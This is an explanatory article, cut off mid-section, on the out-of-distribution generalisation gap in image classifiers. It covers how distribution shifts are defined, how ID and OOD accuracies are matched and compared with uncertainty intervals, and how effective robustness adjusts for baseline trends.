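# The out-of-distribution generalisation gap as a measure of robustness

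## What the out-of-distribution gap is

The out-of-distribution generalisation gap is the difference between a machine-learning model's performance on data like its training data and its performance on data that differ from the training data. Researchers use it to measure robustness, which is how much of its performance a model keeps when conditions change. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture.

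ResNet-50, a neural network with 50 layers, is a common reference model. After training on photographs, it correctly identifies the object in 76.1% of new photographs and 24.1% of black-and-white drawings of the same kinds of object, according to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). The gap is 52.0 percentage points.

The drawings come from ImageNet-Sketch, a test set that *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced. Its makers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, kept to black-and-white results, collected 100 images per class and removed the bad ones by hand to reach 50. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to make up the number. AlexNet, an older network from 2012, classifies only 12.0% of the drawings correctly. Among its errors, it labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as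 a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. The makers conjecture that it makes such errors because it relies on local patterns, such as a curve or a patch of fur, when recognising the drawing requires attention to the overall shape.

The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that follows the categories of WordNet, a lexical database of English. According to *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), the original plan was to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 categories with 500 to 1,000 clean images each. Most research uses a smaller version with 1,000 classes (goldfish, parachute, acoustic guitar, giant panda), about 1.3 million training images and a validation set of 50,000, which serves in practice as the test set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the CLIP family of image models, noted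 that most robustness studies to that date had tested only models trained on ImageNet. It warned against generalising too far from their results, because it was unclear how much of the failure was due to deep learning and how much to ImageNet.

### Three sets of data

A distribution here is the process that produces examples, described by how likely each pair of input and correct label is to occur. The training data come from the training distribution. An in-distribution (ID) test set contains new examples gathered from the same source by the same procedure. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different distribution, and the change from the training distribution to this one is called a distribution shift.

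The difference between the training and test distributions can be small. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on new UN documents is in distribution, while testing it on requests from ordinary users is out of distribution, even if the requests differ only in having shorter sentences or using certain words more or less often.

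The OOD gap is then a subtraction:

$$\text{OOD gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{OOD}}$$

in percentage points, with both accuracies taken over the same classes. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the 52.0 points above need no adjustment. ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, covers only 200 of them, and there the ID figure has to come from the same 200.

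The OOD gap differs from the older generalisation gap, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as the difference between a model's fit on its training data and its fit on test data from the same distribution. A large generalisation gap is a sign of overfitting, which means the model has memorised its training examples and does poorly on new ones of the same kind. The OOD gap instead compares results on two test sets, both new to the model. A classifier trained on photographs can therefore have almost no generalisation gap and a very large OOD gap, if it does well on new photographs but poorly on other kinds of image.

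The same textbook describes a case in which an ID test would have missed a classifier's flaw. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and testing it on a held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed this. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease, and those differences would not separate sick patients from healthy ones in real use.

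### Kinds of shift

The input is $x$, its correct label is $y$, the training distribution is $p$, and $q$ denotes whatever changes at test time. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and each standard kind of shift replaces one factor and keeps the other.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not, so $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ becomes $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them, where a cartoon of a cat is still labelled "cat".

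Label shift changes how common each label is but not how each class looks, so $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ becomes $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Medical diagnosis is the usual example. A disease produces the same symptoms from year to year, but its prevalence changes, and a model trained when the disease was rare will underestimate its probability when it is common. ImageNet classifiers encounter this shift on deployment because their training set has roughly equal numbers of images in each class, while some classes are more common than others in the real world.

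Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule, which changes the joint distribution from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ to $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States, and the criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis change between editions of a manual. An answer that was right before the shift can be wrong after it for the same input.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift to these, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only the proportions of the groups change. Arjovsky's cows and camels are an example. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show green pasture and nearly all those of camels show desert, a network can do well by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach, a combination that was rare in training but may be common at test time.

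The usual image benchmarks are meant to test covariate shift. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) group them by whether they vary artistic style, the background behind the object, the location of the camera, or image quality, as in ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. Most cover only one kind of shift. The labels are supposed to stay the same throughout, and ImageNet-Sketch also keeps the classes equally frequent, which rules out label shift by design.

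Concept shift is harder to exclude. AlexNet answered "goblet" for one ImageNet-Sketch drawing labelled "red wine", which counted as an error even though the drawing contained part of a goblet. The "red wine" label came from a search query, whereas the labels on the photographs came from ImageNet's annotation process. Where the two procedures would label the same picture differently, part of the measured gap comes from the difference in labelling.

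### Average case, worst case and detection

"Robustness" has a second common meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to run together. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered very slightly, with a particular classifier in view, so as to make that classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, complain that the popularity of this work had made "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeable in the literature. They set two formulas side by side. For a classifier $f$ and a set $C$ of corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise, corruption robustness is

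$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

which is the probability of a correct answer on an image from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$ after a corruption, averaged over corruptions in proportion to how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

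where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $b$ is a small limit on its size. The average over corruptions has given way to a minimum over everything an attacker could do within the limit. (Read literally, this formula picks one $\delta$ for all images. Attackers usually fit a new one to each image, which can only make the score worse.)

An OOD gap on a fixed test set belongs with the first formula. Nobody chose the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch with ResNet-50's weaknesses in mind, and the accuracy is an average over all of them. A model can have a small gap on such a test set and still fail completely against an attacker. Worst-group accuracy, which Yu and colleagues associate with tests of sub-population shift, falls between the two formulas. The evaluator splits the test data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and reports the model's accuracy on the group where it does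 worst.

OOD detection is a different task from OOD generalisation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it, for most purposes, as identifying test inputs whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of a bicycle, neither label is right, and the system should flag the input. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls the appearance of a new category semantic shift, as opposed to covariate shift, where the meaning of the image stays the same and other features change. In OOD generalisation, the classes are the same as in training, and the model has to classify the inputs correctly. A system that flagged every drawing as unfamiliar would be a fair detector of drawings, but it would score zero on ImageNet-Sketch because it would never classify them. In some settings a system should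 reject any input that differs from its training data (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentions game-playing systems that were never meant to transfer), but the OOD gap is not useful there.

### Out of which distribution?

The main difficulty with the measure is that "out of distribution" means only that data differ from the training data, without specifying how. Arjovsky defines in-distribution generalisation and calls every other problem "out of distribution". A drawing, a foggy photograph and a photograph from another country all fit that description, but a model may cope with one and fail on another.

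Other fields have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an "OOD" evaluation may involve a new starting state, new sensors, new dynamics, a new reward or several of these together, and that the label does not specify which. In natural language processing, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) added two categories, "assumed shift" and "multiple shifts", for studies that fitted none of its three main types.

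A gap is therefore always relative to a named training set and a named test set, so a model has no single OOD gap. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for a large vision model of the same name, with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet added on top. It scores 88.4% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, it scores 81.4%, a gap of 7.0 points. On ImageNet-Sketch it scores 71.3%, a gap of 17.1 points.

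The training set matters as much, and people forget it more often. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports results for the same network design, ConvNeXt-B, with different training sets. Trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet alone, the network has a gap of 45.6 points on the drawings (83.8% against 38.2%). With prior training on the much larger ImageNet-22K, and with larger input images, the gap is 35.2 points (86.8% against 51.6%). The drawings were the same in both cases, but the training distribution and the image size were different. For models trained on web-scale data, hundreds of millions of items or more, it is often unclear whether drawings are outside the training distribution at all.

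Even a very large training set does not cover every kind of input. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, but it classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly. Its developers found that a simple statistical model using raw pixels did better. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling those digits, so MNIST was out of distribution for CLIP, although it is easy for a model trained on it.

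The formal version makes the missing choice explicit. Let each possible test condition be an "environment" $e$ with its own distribution over inputs and labels. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ in that environment. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate, and the OOD gap is the risk in the test environment minus the risk in the training environment. A single benchmark supplies a single test environment. To speak of OOD performance in general, one needs a whole family of them, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, and Arjovsky's main definition takes the worst:

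$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

One could instead average over the family, weighting each environment by its probability. Arjovsky accepts that this would make sense but doubts that people can often specify those probabilities. He also concedes that the maximum depends only on the hardest environment, so two models that perform equally well there get the same score even if one is worse everywhere else.

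Both versions require specifying which distributions belong to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. It cannot include every possible distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates why with a test distribution that has the same images as the original but swaps the labels "cat" and "dog", so no model could do well on both. Adversarial robustness corresponds to choosing the family of all distributions that an attacker can reach by making small changes to the training distribution.

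One of Arjovsky's examples shows that the choice of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ can change which predictor is more robust. A quantity $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus random noise, and a second measurement $X_2$ equals $\beta Y$ plus random noise, where $X_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The number $\beta$ differs between environments, and the training data come from two of them, with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. If we use $X_1$ as the predictor, the expected squared error is 1 in every environment. If we use $X_2/15$, it is $2(\beta/15 - 1)^2 + 1/225$, which is about 0.23 in both training environments. If $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains only values of $\beta$ between 10 and 20, $X_2/15$ is much more robust. If $\beta$ can be any real number, $X_1$ is more robust, because the error of $X_2/15$ has no upper limit. At $\beta = -200$, for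 example, it is about 411.

The training data do contain a hint, because the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ changes from one training environment to the other and the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ does not. Arjovsky builds a method on this difference. But whether $\beta$ could ever be $-200$ can't be determined from the training data, so whoever defines the test has to supply that fact.

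## Computing the gap

Once somebody has chosen a training set and a test set, computing the gap takes five steps:

1. Fix the model, meaning one particular set of trained weights.
2. Match the classes of the ID and OOD test sets.
3. Score the model on both sets, preparing the images and reading off the answers in the same way.
4. Subtract the OOD accuracy from the ID accuracy.
5. Attach an uncertainty to the result.

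### Fixing the model

Both accuracies have to come from the same weights and the same evaluation code. Copying the ID accuracy from one paper and the OOD accuracy from another can misstate the gap. When Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, re-ran the published weights of one CLIP model, their results on certain tasks differed by as much as 6% from the figures on OpenAI's website. Most of their re-runs matched the published numbers, but it is impossible to tell which numbers will match without re-running the models.

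Training also produces many saved versions of a network. ImageNet researchers often pick the one that does best on the validation set, then use the same set as the ID test set. That set is therefore "not a true test set", according to *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the results page of the image model library timm. The choice favours versions that happen to do well on those particular images, which tends to make the ID accuracy, and therefore the gap, slightly too large. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), the researchers instead picked the version that did best on 10,240 images set aside from the training set.

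### Matching the classes

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R's 200 classes. The gap depends on which in-distribution error one subtracts from this rate.

| ID test set | ID error | ImageNet-R error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 23.9% | 63.9% | 40.0 points |
| The same 200 classes | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |

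Only the 56.0 is an OOD gap. The 40.0 also includes the effect of changing the classes. It is 16.0 points smaller because ResNet-50 does better on photographs of these 200 classes than on photographs of all 1,000. That is not surprising, since Hendrycks and colleagues picked the classes partly to avoid pairs that annotators would struggle to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

The mistake doesn't cancel out when one compares two models. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, or training on images altered to fool it (here by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels in any pixel). Its error is 46.2% on all 1,000 classes and 25.1% on the 200, so its gap is 22.4 points unmatched and 43.5 points matched. Adversarial training appears to cut the gap by 17.6 points if the classes aren't matched, but the correct figure is 12.5.

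It is standard practice to compute ID and OOD accuracy on the same classes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) restrict the ImageNet test set to the classes in each OOD set "so that the accuracies are comparable". ObjectNet, one of their OOD sets, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so they compute the ID accuracy for that comparison on those 113 classes.

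The gap also depends on the class frequencies in each set. Suppose a model's accuracy on pizzas is 95% in photographs and 80% in drawings, and its accuracy on flutes is 60% in photographs and 40% in drawings. If the photographs are half pizzas and half flutes, the ID accuracy is 77.5%. If nine drawings in ten are of pizzas, the OOD accuracy is 76%. The gap is then only 1.5 points, although the model lost 15 points on one class and 20 on the other. This change in class frequencies is called label shift. One can easily remove its effect by averaging the accuracies of the classes, which gives 60% for the drawings and a gap of 17.5 points, or by resampling the ID images until their class frequencies match the OOD set. Taori and colleagues did the latter for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

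### Turning outputs into answers

A network trained on ImageNet outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class. ImageNet-R contains only 200 of those classes, so the evaluator can take the network's answer to be the most probable class among all 1,000 or among just those 200.

The restricted rule can raise accuracy but not lower it. If the right class has the highest probability of all 1,000, it also has the highest of the 200, and some images where the network gave the highest probability to one of the other 800 classes now count as correct. The gap can grow or shrink, depending on which test set gains more. If the restriction added 10 points to the ID accuracy and 4 to the OOD accuracy, the gap would grow by 6 points. The serious error is to restrict the predictions on only one test set, which makes the gap too small if that set is ImageNet-R and too large if it is the ID set.

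Papers differ on whether to restrict a model's predictions to the classes in the test set. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* does so for each test set. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) lists ImageNet-R as a 1,000-class dataset, which suggests that its model could choose any of the 1,000. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes ImageNet-R with the original ImageNet label numbers, so users who score it like ordinary ImageNet leave the predictions unrestricted.

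Hendrycks and colleagues do not state which rule they used to get the 63.9% and the 7.9%. The low ID error suggests that they restricted the predictions to the 200 classes. About 30 of those classes are dog breeds, and ImageNet has many other breeds that a network could confuse with them, so it would be odd for the error to fall from 23.9% to 7.9% if the network could still predict the other classes. But this is an inference, and easier classes could explain part of the fall. Anyone comparing a new model with these figures should first run a standard ResNet-50 under both rules to see which one reproduces them.

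That run also reveals mismatched class numbers. If a program numbers ImageNet-R's 200 folders from 0 to 199 but the network numbers its classes from 0 to 999, the program will mark nearly every answer wrong. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* includes a list that converts one numbering to the other.

Some test sets have broader labels than ImageNet, so one label covers several ImageNet classes. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the classes under a label. If a network gives 0.35 to "red fox", 0.30 to "tabby cat" and 0.25 to "Egyptian cat", the prediction is "cat", with a total of 0.55. Taking the single most likely class would give "fox". Both rules are defensible, but the ID and OOD scores have to use the same one.

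The in-distribution and OOD images must also be resized and cropped in the same way, to the same input size. If the OOD images have been edited, the editing may itself cause errors. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers pasted objects onto new backgrounds, so they had to make sure that they were measuring the effect of the background and not of the pasting. They compared each classifier's results on 800 original images with its results on 800 check images, and dropped the classifier from that image set if the number of correct answers differed by more than 8.

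### The uncertainty of a gap

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. For a fixed model and two separate sets of images, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_{\text{ID}}(1-e_{\text{ID}})}{n_{\text{ID}}} + \frac{e_{\text{OOD}}(1-e_{\text{OOD}})}{n_{\text{OOD}}}}$$

where $e$ is an error rate and $n$ a number of images. Each term is the variance of one error rate, and the variances of independent samples add.

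ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the 200 matched classes have 10,000. ImageNet-R has 30,000. For ResNet-50 this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.079 \times 0.921}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.639 \times 0.361}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.0039$$

or 0.39 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, about ±0.8 points, so the gap is 56.0 with an interval from 55.2 to 56.8.

Papers more often put an interval on each accuracy than on the gap. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution and so remain valid for small test sets and for accuracies near 0 or 100%. Taori and colleagues use the same method at 99.5%. Adding the half-widths of the two accuracy intervals gives an interval for the gap that is too wide (±1.1 points in the ResNet-50 example), because the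 two estimates are unlikely to be off by their full half-widths in opposite directions.

Smaller test sets give wider intervals. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses only 10 images per class from its OOD sets to save computation. With 10 images from each of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, the ±0.8 would become about ±2.2. The paper also takes images from each style in turn (art, cartoon and so on) to cover as many styles as possible. This changes the mix of styles, so the result no longer estimates accuracy on the full ImageNet-R.

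### When the images are the same

The formula above assumes that the two test sets contain different images. ImageNet-C violates this assumption because Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by corrupting the ImageNet validation images. A photograph that is hard to classify when clean is usually also hard to classify when fog is added, so the two error rates are positively correlated across samples of photographs.

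The remedy is to work with each image's own change. Let $p_{\text{lost}}$ be the share of images that the model classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly when corrupted, and $p_{\text{gained}}$ the share for which the reverse holds. Then

$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{lost}} - p_{\text{gained}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{lost}} + p_{\text{gained}} - (p_{\text{lost}} - p_{\text{gained}})^2}{n}}$$

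Suppose a corruption raises ResNet-50's error on the 50,000 images from 23.9% to 43.9%, with 22% of the images changing from correctly to incorrectly classified and 2% changing the other way. The paired formula gives a gap of 20.0 ± 0.4 points, while the unpaired formula would give 20.0 ± 0.6.

Another mistake, treating corrupted versions of the same photograph as independent, makes the interval much too narrow. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to 50,000 photographs, which makes 75 versions of each and 3.75 million images in all. If a model gets 40% of these images right, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.05 points on that accuracy. If the model's answers were all right or all wrong for the 75 versions of any one photograph, the interval would be ±0.43 points. The correct interval lies between these two. To get the gap's standard error,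 one subtracts the share of each photograph's 75 versions that the model gets right from its result on the clean photograph (1 or 0), then computes the standard error of the mean of those 50,000 differences.

Pairing also applies to two models that take the same test. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that self-attention, a design that helps a network relate distant parts of an image, increases the gap on ImageNet-R. In their comparison on ResNet-50 it goes from 56.0 to 56.2 points. Without the image-by-image answers one can't compute the paired interval, but 0.2 points is very little next to a sampling error of ±0.8 on each gap. (Their comparisons on three larger networks, with another kind of self-attention, show increases of 0.7, 1.5 and 2.5 points, which is better evidence.)

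### Training the model again

All these intervals are computed with the weights fixed, which is right for a claim about one trained network. An interval for a claim about a training method also has to include the variation between training runs, because a different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the images, and so produces a different network.

To include this, one trains several networks that differ only in the seed and reports the mean and spread of their gaps. With $k$ networks and a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the standard error of the mean gap is roughly $\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + s^2/k}$. If $s$ were 0.5 points, the ±0.8 for ResNet-50 would become ±1.2 with one network and ±0.9 with five. More seeds cannot reduce the uncertainty below ±0.8, because all the networks are tested on the same images.

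Hendrycks and colleagues report one figure per method, with no measure of spread. They mention that a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase scored 80.6 on mCE, ImageNet-C's summary measure, where lower is better, while the usual ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Most papers would call both networks "ResNet-50", yet their scores differ by 3.9. The code changed as well as the seed, so this difference does not isolate the effect of chance.

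### Three ways to compare two accuracies

The OOD gap is the absolute drop in accuracy. With $a$ for accuracy and $e = 1 - a$ for error, researchers also use two ratios:

$$\text{share of accuracy retained} = \frac{a_{\text{OOD}}}{a_{\text{ID}}}$$

$$\text{ratio of errors} = \frac{e_{\text{OOD}}}{e_{\text{ID}}}$$

The three measures can rank models differently. A model whose error rate rises from 1% to 5% loses 4 points of accuracy and retains 96% of its original accuracy, but its error rate is five times as high. A model whose error rate rises from 20% to 40% loses 20 points and retains 75%, but its error rate only doubles.

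For the two versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, all three agree:

| Model | ID error | OOD error | Absolute drop | Accuracy retained | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points | 39.2% | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 points | 41.9% | 2.7 |

The adversarially trained network has the smaller gap, keeps a larger share of its accuracy and has the lower ratio of errors, but it is less accurate than the standard network on both test sets. Its accuracy is 17.2 points lower on the photographs (1,720 fewer correct out of 10,000) and 4.7 points lower on the renditions (1,410 fewer out of 30,000). Sampling error can't explain these differences. The gap is smaller only because accuracy fell more on the photographs than on the renditions.

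In the extreme case, a program that guesses at random among the 200 classes is right 0.5% of the time on any test set with those classes. Its gap is zero, it retains all its accuracy and its ratio of errors is 1, so it gets a perfect score on all three measures.

Feuer and colleagues guard against this by calling a classifier OOD-robust only if it retains at least 90% of its accuracy and also scores at least 75% on ImageNet. Their results show why the second condition is needed. One small CLIP-style model scored 36.0% on ImageNet and retained 71.5% of that accuracy on shifted images, while an ordinary ResNet-34 scored 73.3% and retained 42.3%. Multiplying each pair of figures gives an accuracy on the shifted images of roughly 26% for the CLIP-style model and roughly 31% for the ResNet-34. Taori and colleagues instead adjust for ID accuracy with a measure called effective robustness, which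 compares a model's OOD accuracy with the trend across other models.

Whichever formula is used, the gap has to be reported with both accuracies, because it can shrink either when a model improves on the shifted data or when it gets worse on the ordinary data. Reporting both also lets readers check the arithmetic. For one version of a training method, Hendrycks and colleagues list an in-distribution error of 7.9%, an OOD error of 60.3% and a gap of 55.1 points, but the difference is 52.4. An OOD error of 63.0% would give 55.1, so somebody may have swapped two digits.

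## Adjusting the gap for in-distribution accuracy

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, even if nobody has tried to make it robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but B loses 14 points and A loses only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. They call ID accuracy a confounder because it affects OOD accuracy regardless of robustness. A model as accurate as B on ordinary images should perhaps have scored well above 76% on the shifted ones.

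To say how far above, one needs to know how ordinary models behave.

### Effective and relative robustness

Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that a baseline trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the accuracy above that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero. Adding and subtracting the ID accuracy shows how $\rho$ relates to the OOD gap:

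$$\rho = \underbrace{\big(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}} - \beta(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}})\big)}_{\text{expected gap}} - \underbrace{\big(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{OOD}}\big)}_{\text{measured gap}}$$

A positive $\rho$ therefore means that the gap is smaller than usual for a model of that accuracy.

A technique can raise $\rho$ and still be useless, if it lowers both accuracies but lowers the ID accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that has had some treatment with the same model $f$ without it:

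$$\tau(f') = \text{accuracy}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{accuracy}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the previous section had a smaller gap on ImageNet-R than the standard one, but its $\tau$ is −4.7 points. A useful technique should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive.

### Fitting the baseline

The baseline comes from a regression across many models:

1. Collect standard models, meaning models trained only on the ordinary training set and without any technique aimed at robustness.
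2. Measure each model's ID and OOD accuracy on matched classes.
3. Convert every accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.
4. Fit a straight line, $\text{logit(OOD)} = w \cdot \text{logit(ID)} + b$, by least squares.
5. Find the line's value at the ID accuracy of the model under study, and convert it back to an accuracy with $\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$.
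6. Subtract that prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 60% to 61% removes a fortieth of the errors, while going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth, and the second step is larger on the logit scale. The logit also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best straight-line fits. They refitted the line 1,000 times on random resamples of the standard models to show its uncertainty.

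Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$ (an invented baseline). Subtracting 0.6 from a logit multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. Model A's odds on ordinary images are 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of about 2.2 to 1 on the shifted ones, an accuracy of 68.7%. Model B's odds of 9 to 1 become about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2%.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Expected gap | Measured gap | $\rho$ |
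|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.7% | 11.3 points | 5 points | +6.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 83.2% | 6.8 points | 14 points | −7.2 points |

The expected gaps in the table show why the raw gap is a poor measure of progress. When a standard model improves from 80% to 90% ID accuracy along this line, its gap shrinks from 11.3 to 6.8 points, but its effective robustness stays at zero. The gap is widest, at 14.9 points, when ID accuracy is about 57%, and is smaller at lower accuracies.

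### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues applied this method to 204 pretrained ImageNet models in 213 test settings. They list 78 standard models, 86 that use a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than the 1,000-class ImageNet, which add up to 194 rather than 204. The robustness techniques include adversarial training, special kinds of data augmentation and changes to the network's design. Most of the settings are synthetic shifts, such as noise, blur and adversarial attacks, but seven are natural shifts, which use unmodified images.

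On four of the natural shifts the standard models lie close to a line. The usual measure of fit is $r^2$, the share of the variation in (logit-scaled) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It is 1.00 for ImageNetV2, the repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure, and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. For single frames from two sets of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, it is 0.95 and 0.83. Taori and colleagues suggest that YTBB-Robust fits worse because its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps because the video sets are small. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has only 1,109 images, so an accuracy of 60% on it has a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points. (ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, needs two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.)

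Most of the robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness on these natural shifts. The main exception was training on more data, which had a small effect. On ImageNetV2, $\rho$ was +2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and about +1.5 for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million images from JFT-300M, a private Google dataset, had an expected gap of 8.6 points and a measured gap of 7.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M had a $\rho$ of −0.2.

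These figures should be compared with the scatter among standard models. ResNet-50 has a $\rho$ of −0.8 on ImageNetV2, Wide ResNet-101 has −0.9 and SE-ResNeXt-101 has +0.5, though none of them was modified to improve robustness. A $\rho$ of +1 for a single model is therefore weak evidence that its training made it robust. The $\rho$ of a modified ResNet-50 is best compared with the standard ResNet-50's −0.8 rather than with zero.

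The amount of training data does not seem to affect effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on successively halved subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the data, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Cutting the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125 did not change it either. They suggest that the gains from larger datasets may come from diversity or label quality, but also that more data may help only once a dataset is larger than ImageNet, which their subsets could not test.

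Adversarially trained models show why $\tau$ is necessary. Taori and colleagues also used the videos to measure consistency, by comparing a model's accuracy on single frames with its accuracy on the worst frame in the 20-frame neighbourhood of each. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of +6.7 points. The ResNet-50 variants among them had an average $\rho$ of +4.3 and an average $\tau$ of −8.5. On average, these variants lost less accuracy between neighbouring frames than the trend predicts, but they still got the worst frame right less often than an ordinary ResNet-50.

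A few techniques had positive $\rho$ and $\tau$, but only on one test set. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a $\rho$ of +5.4 and a $\tau$ of +6.3 on single frames from YTBB-Robust, where the baseline fits worst. On ImageNetV2, its $\rho$ was −0.2.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is measured against a trend, so its usefulness depends on how widely such trends hold. To test this, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), satellite images, photographs from wildlife cameras, and a task of estimating the position of objects in computer-generated scenes. They plotted OOD against ID accuracy after transforming both with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which is the inverse of the normal distribution function and is similar in shape to the logit.

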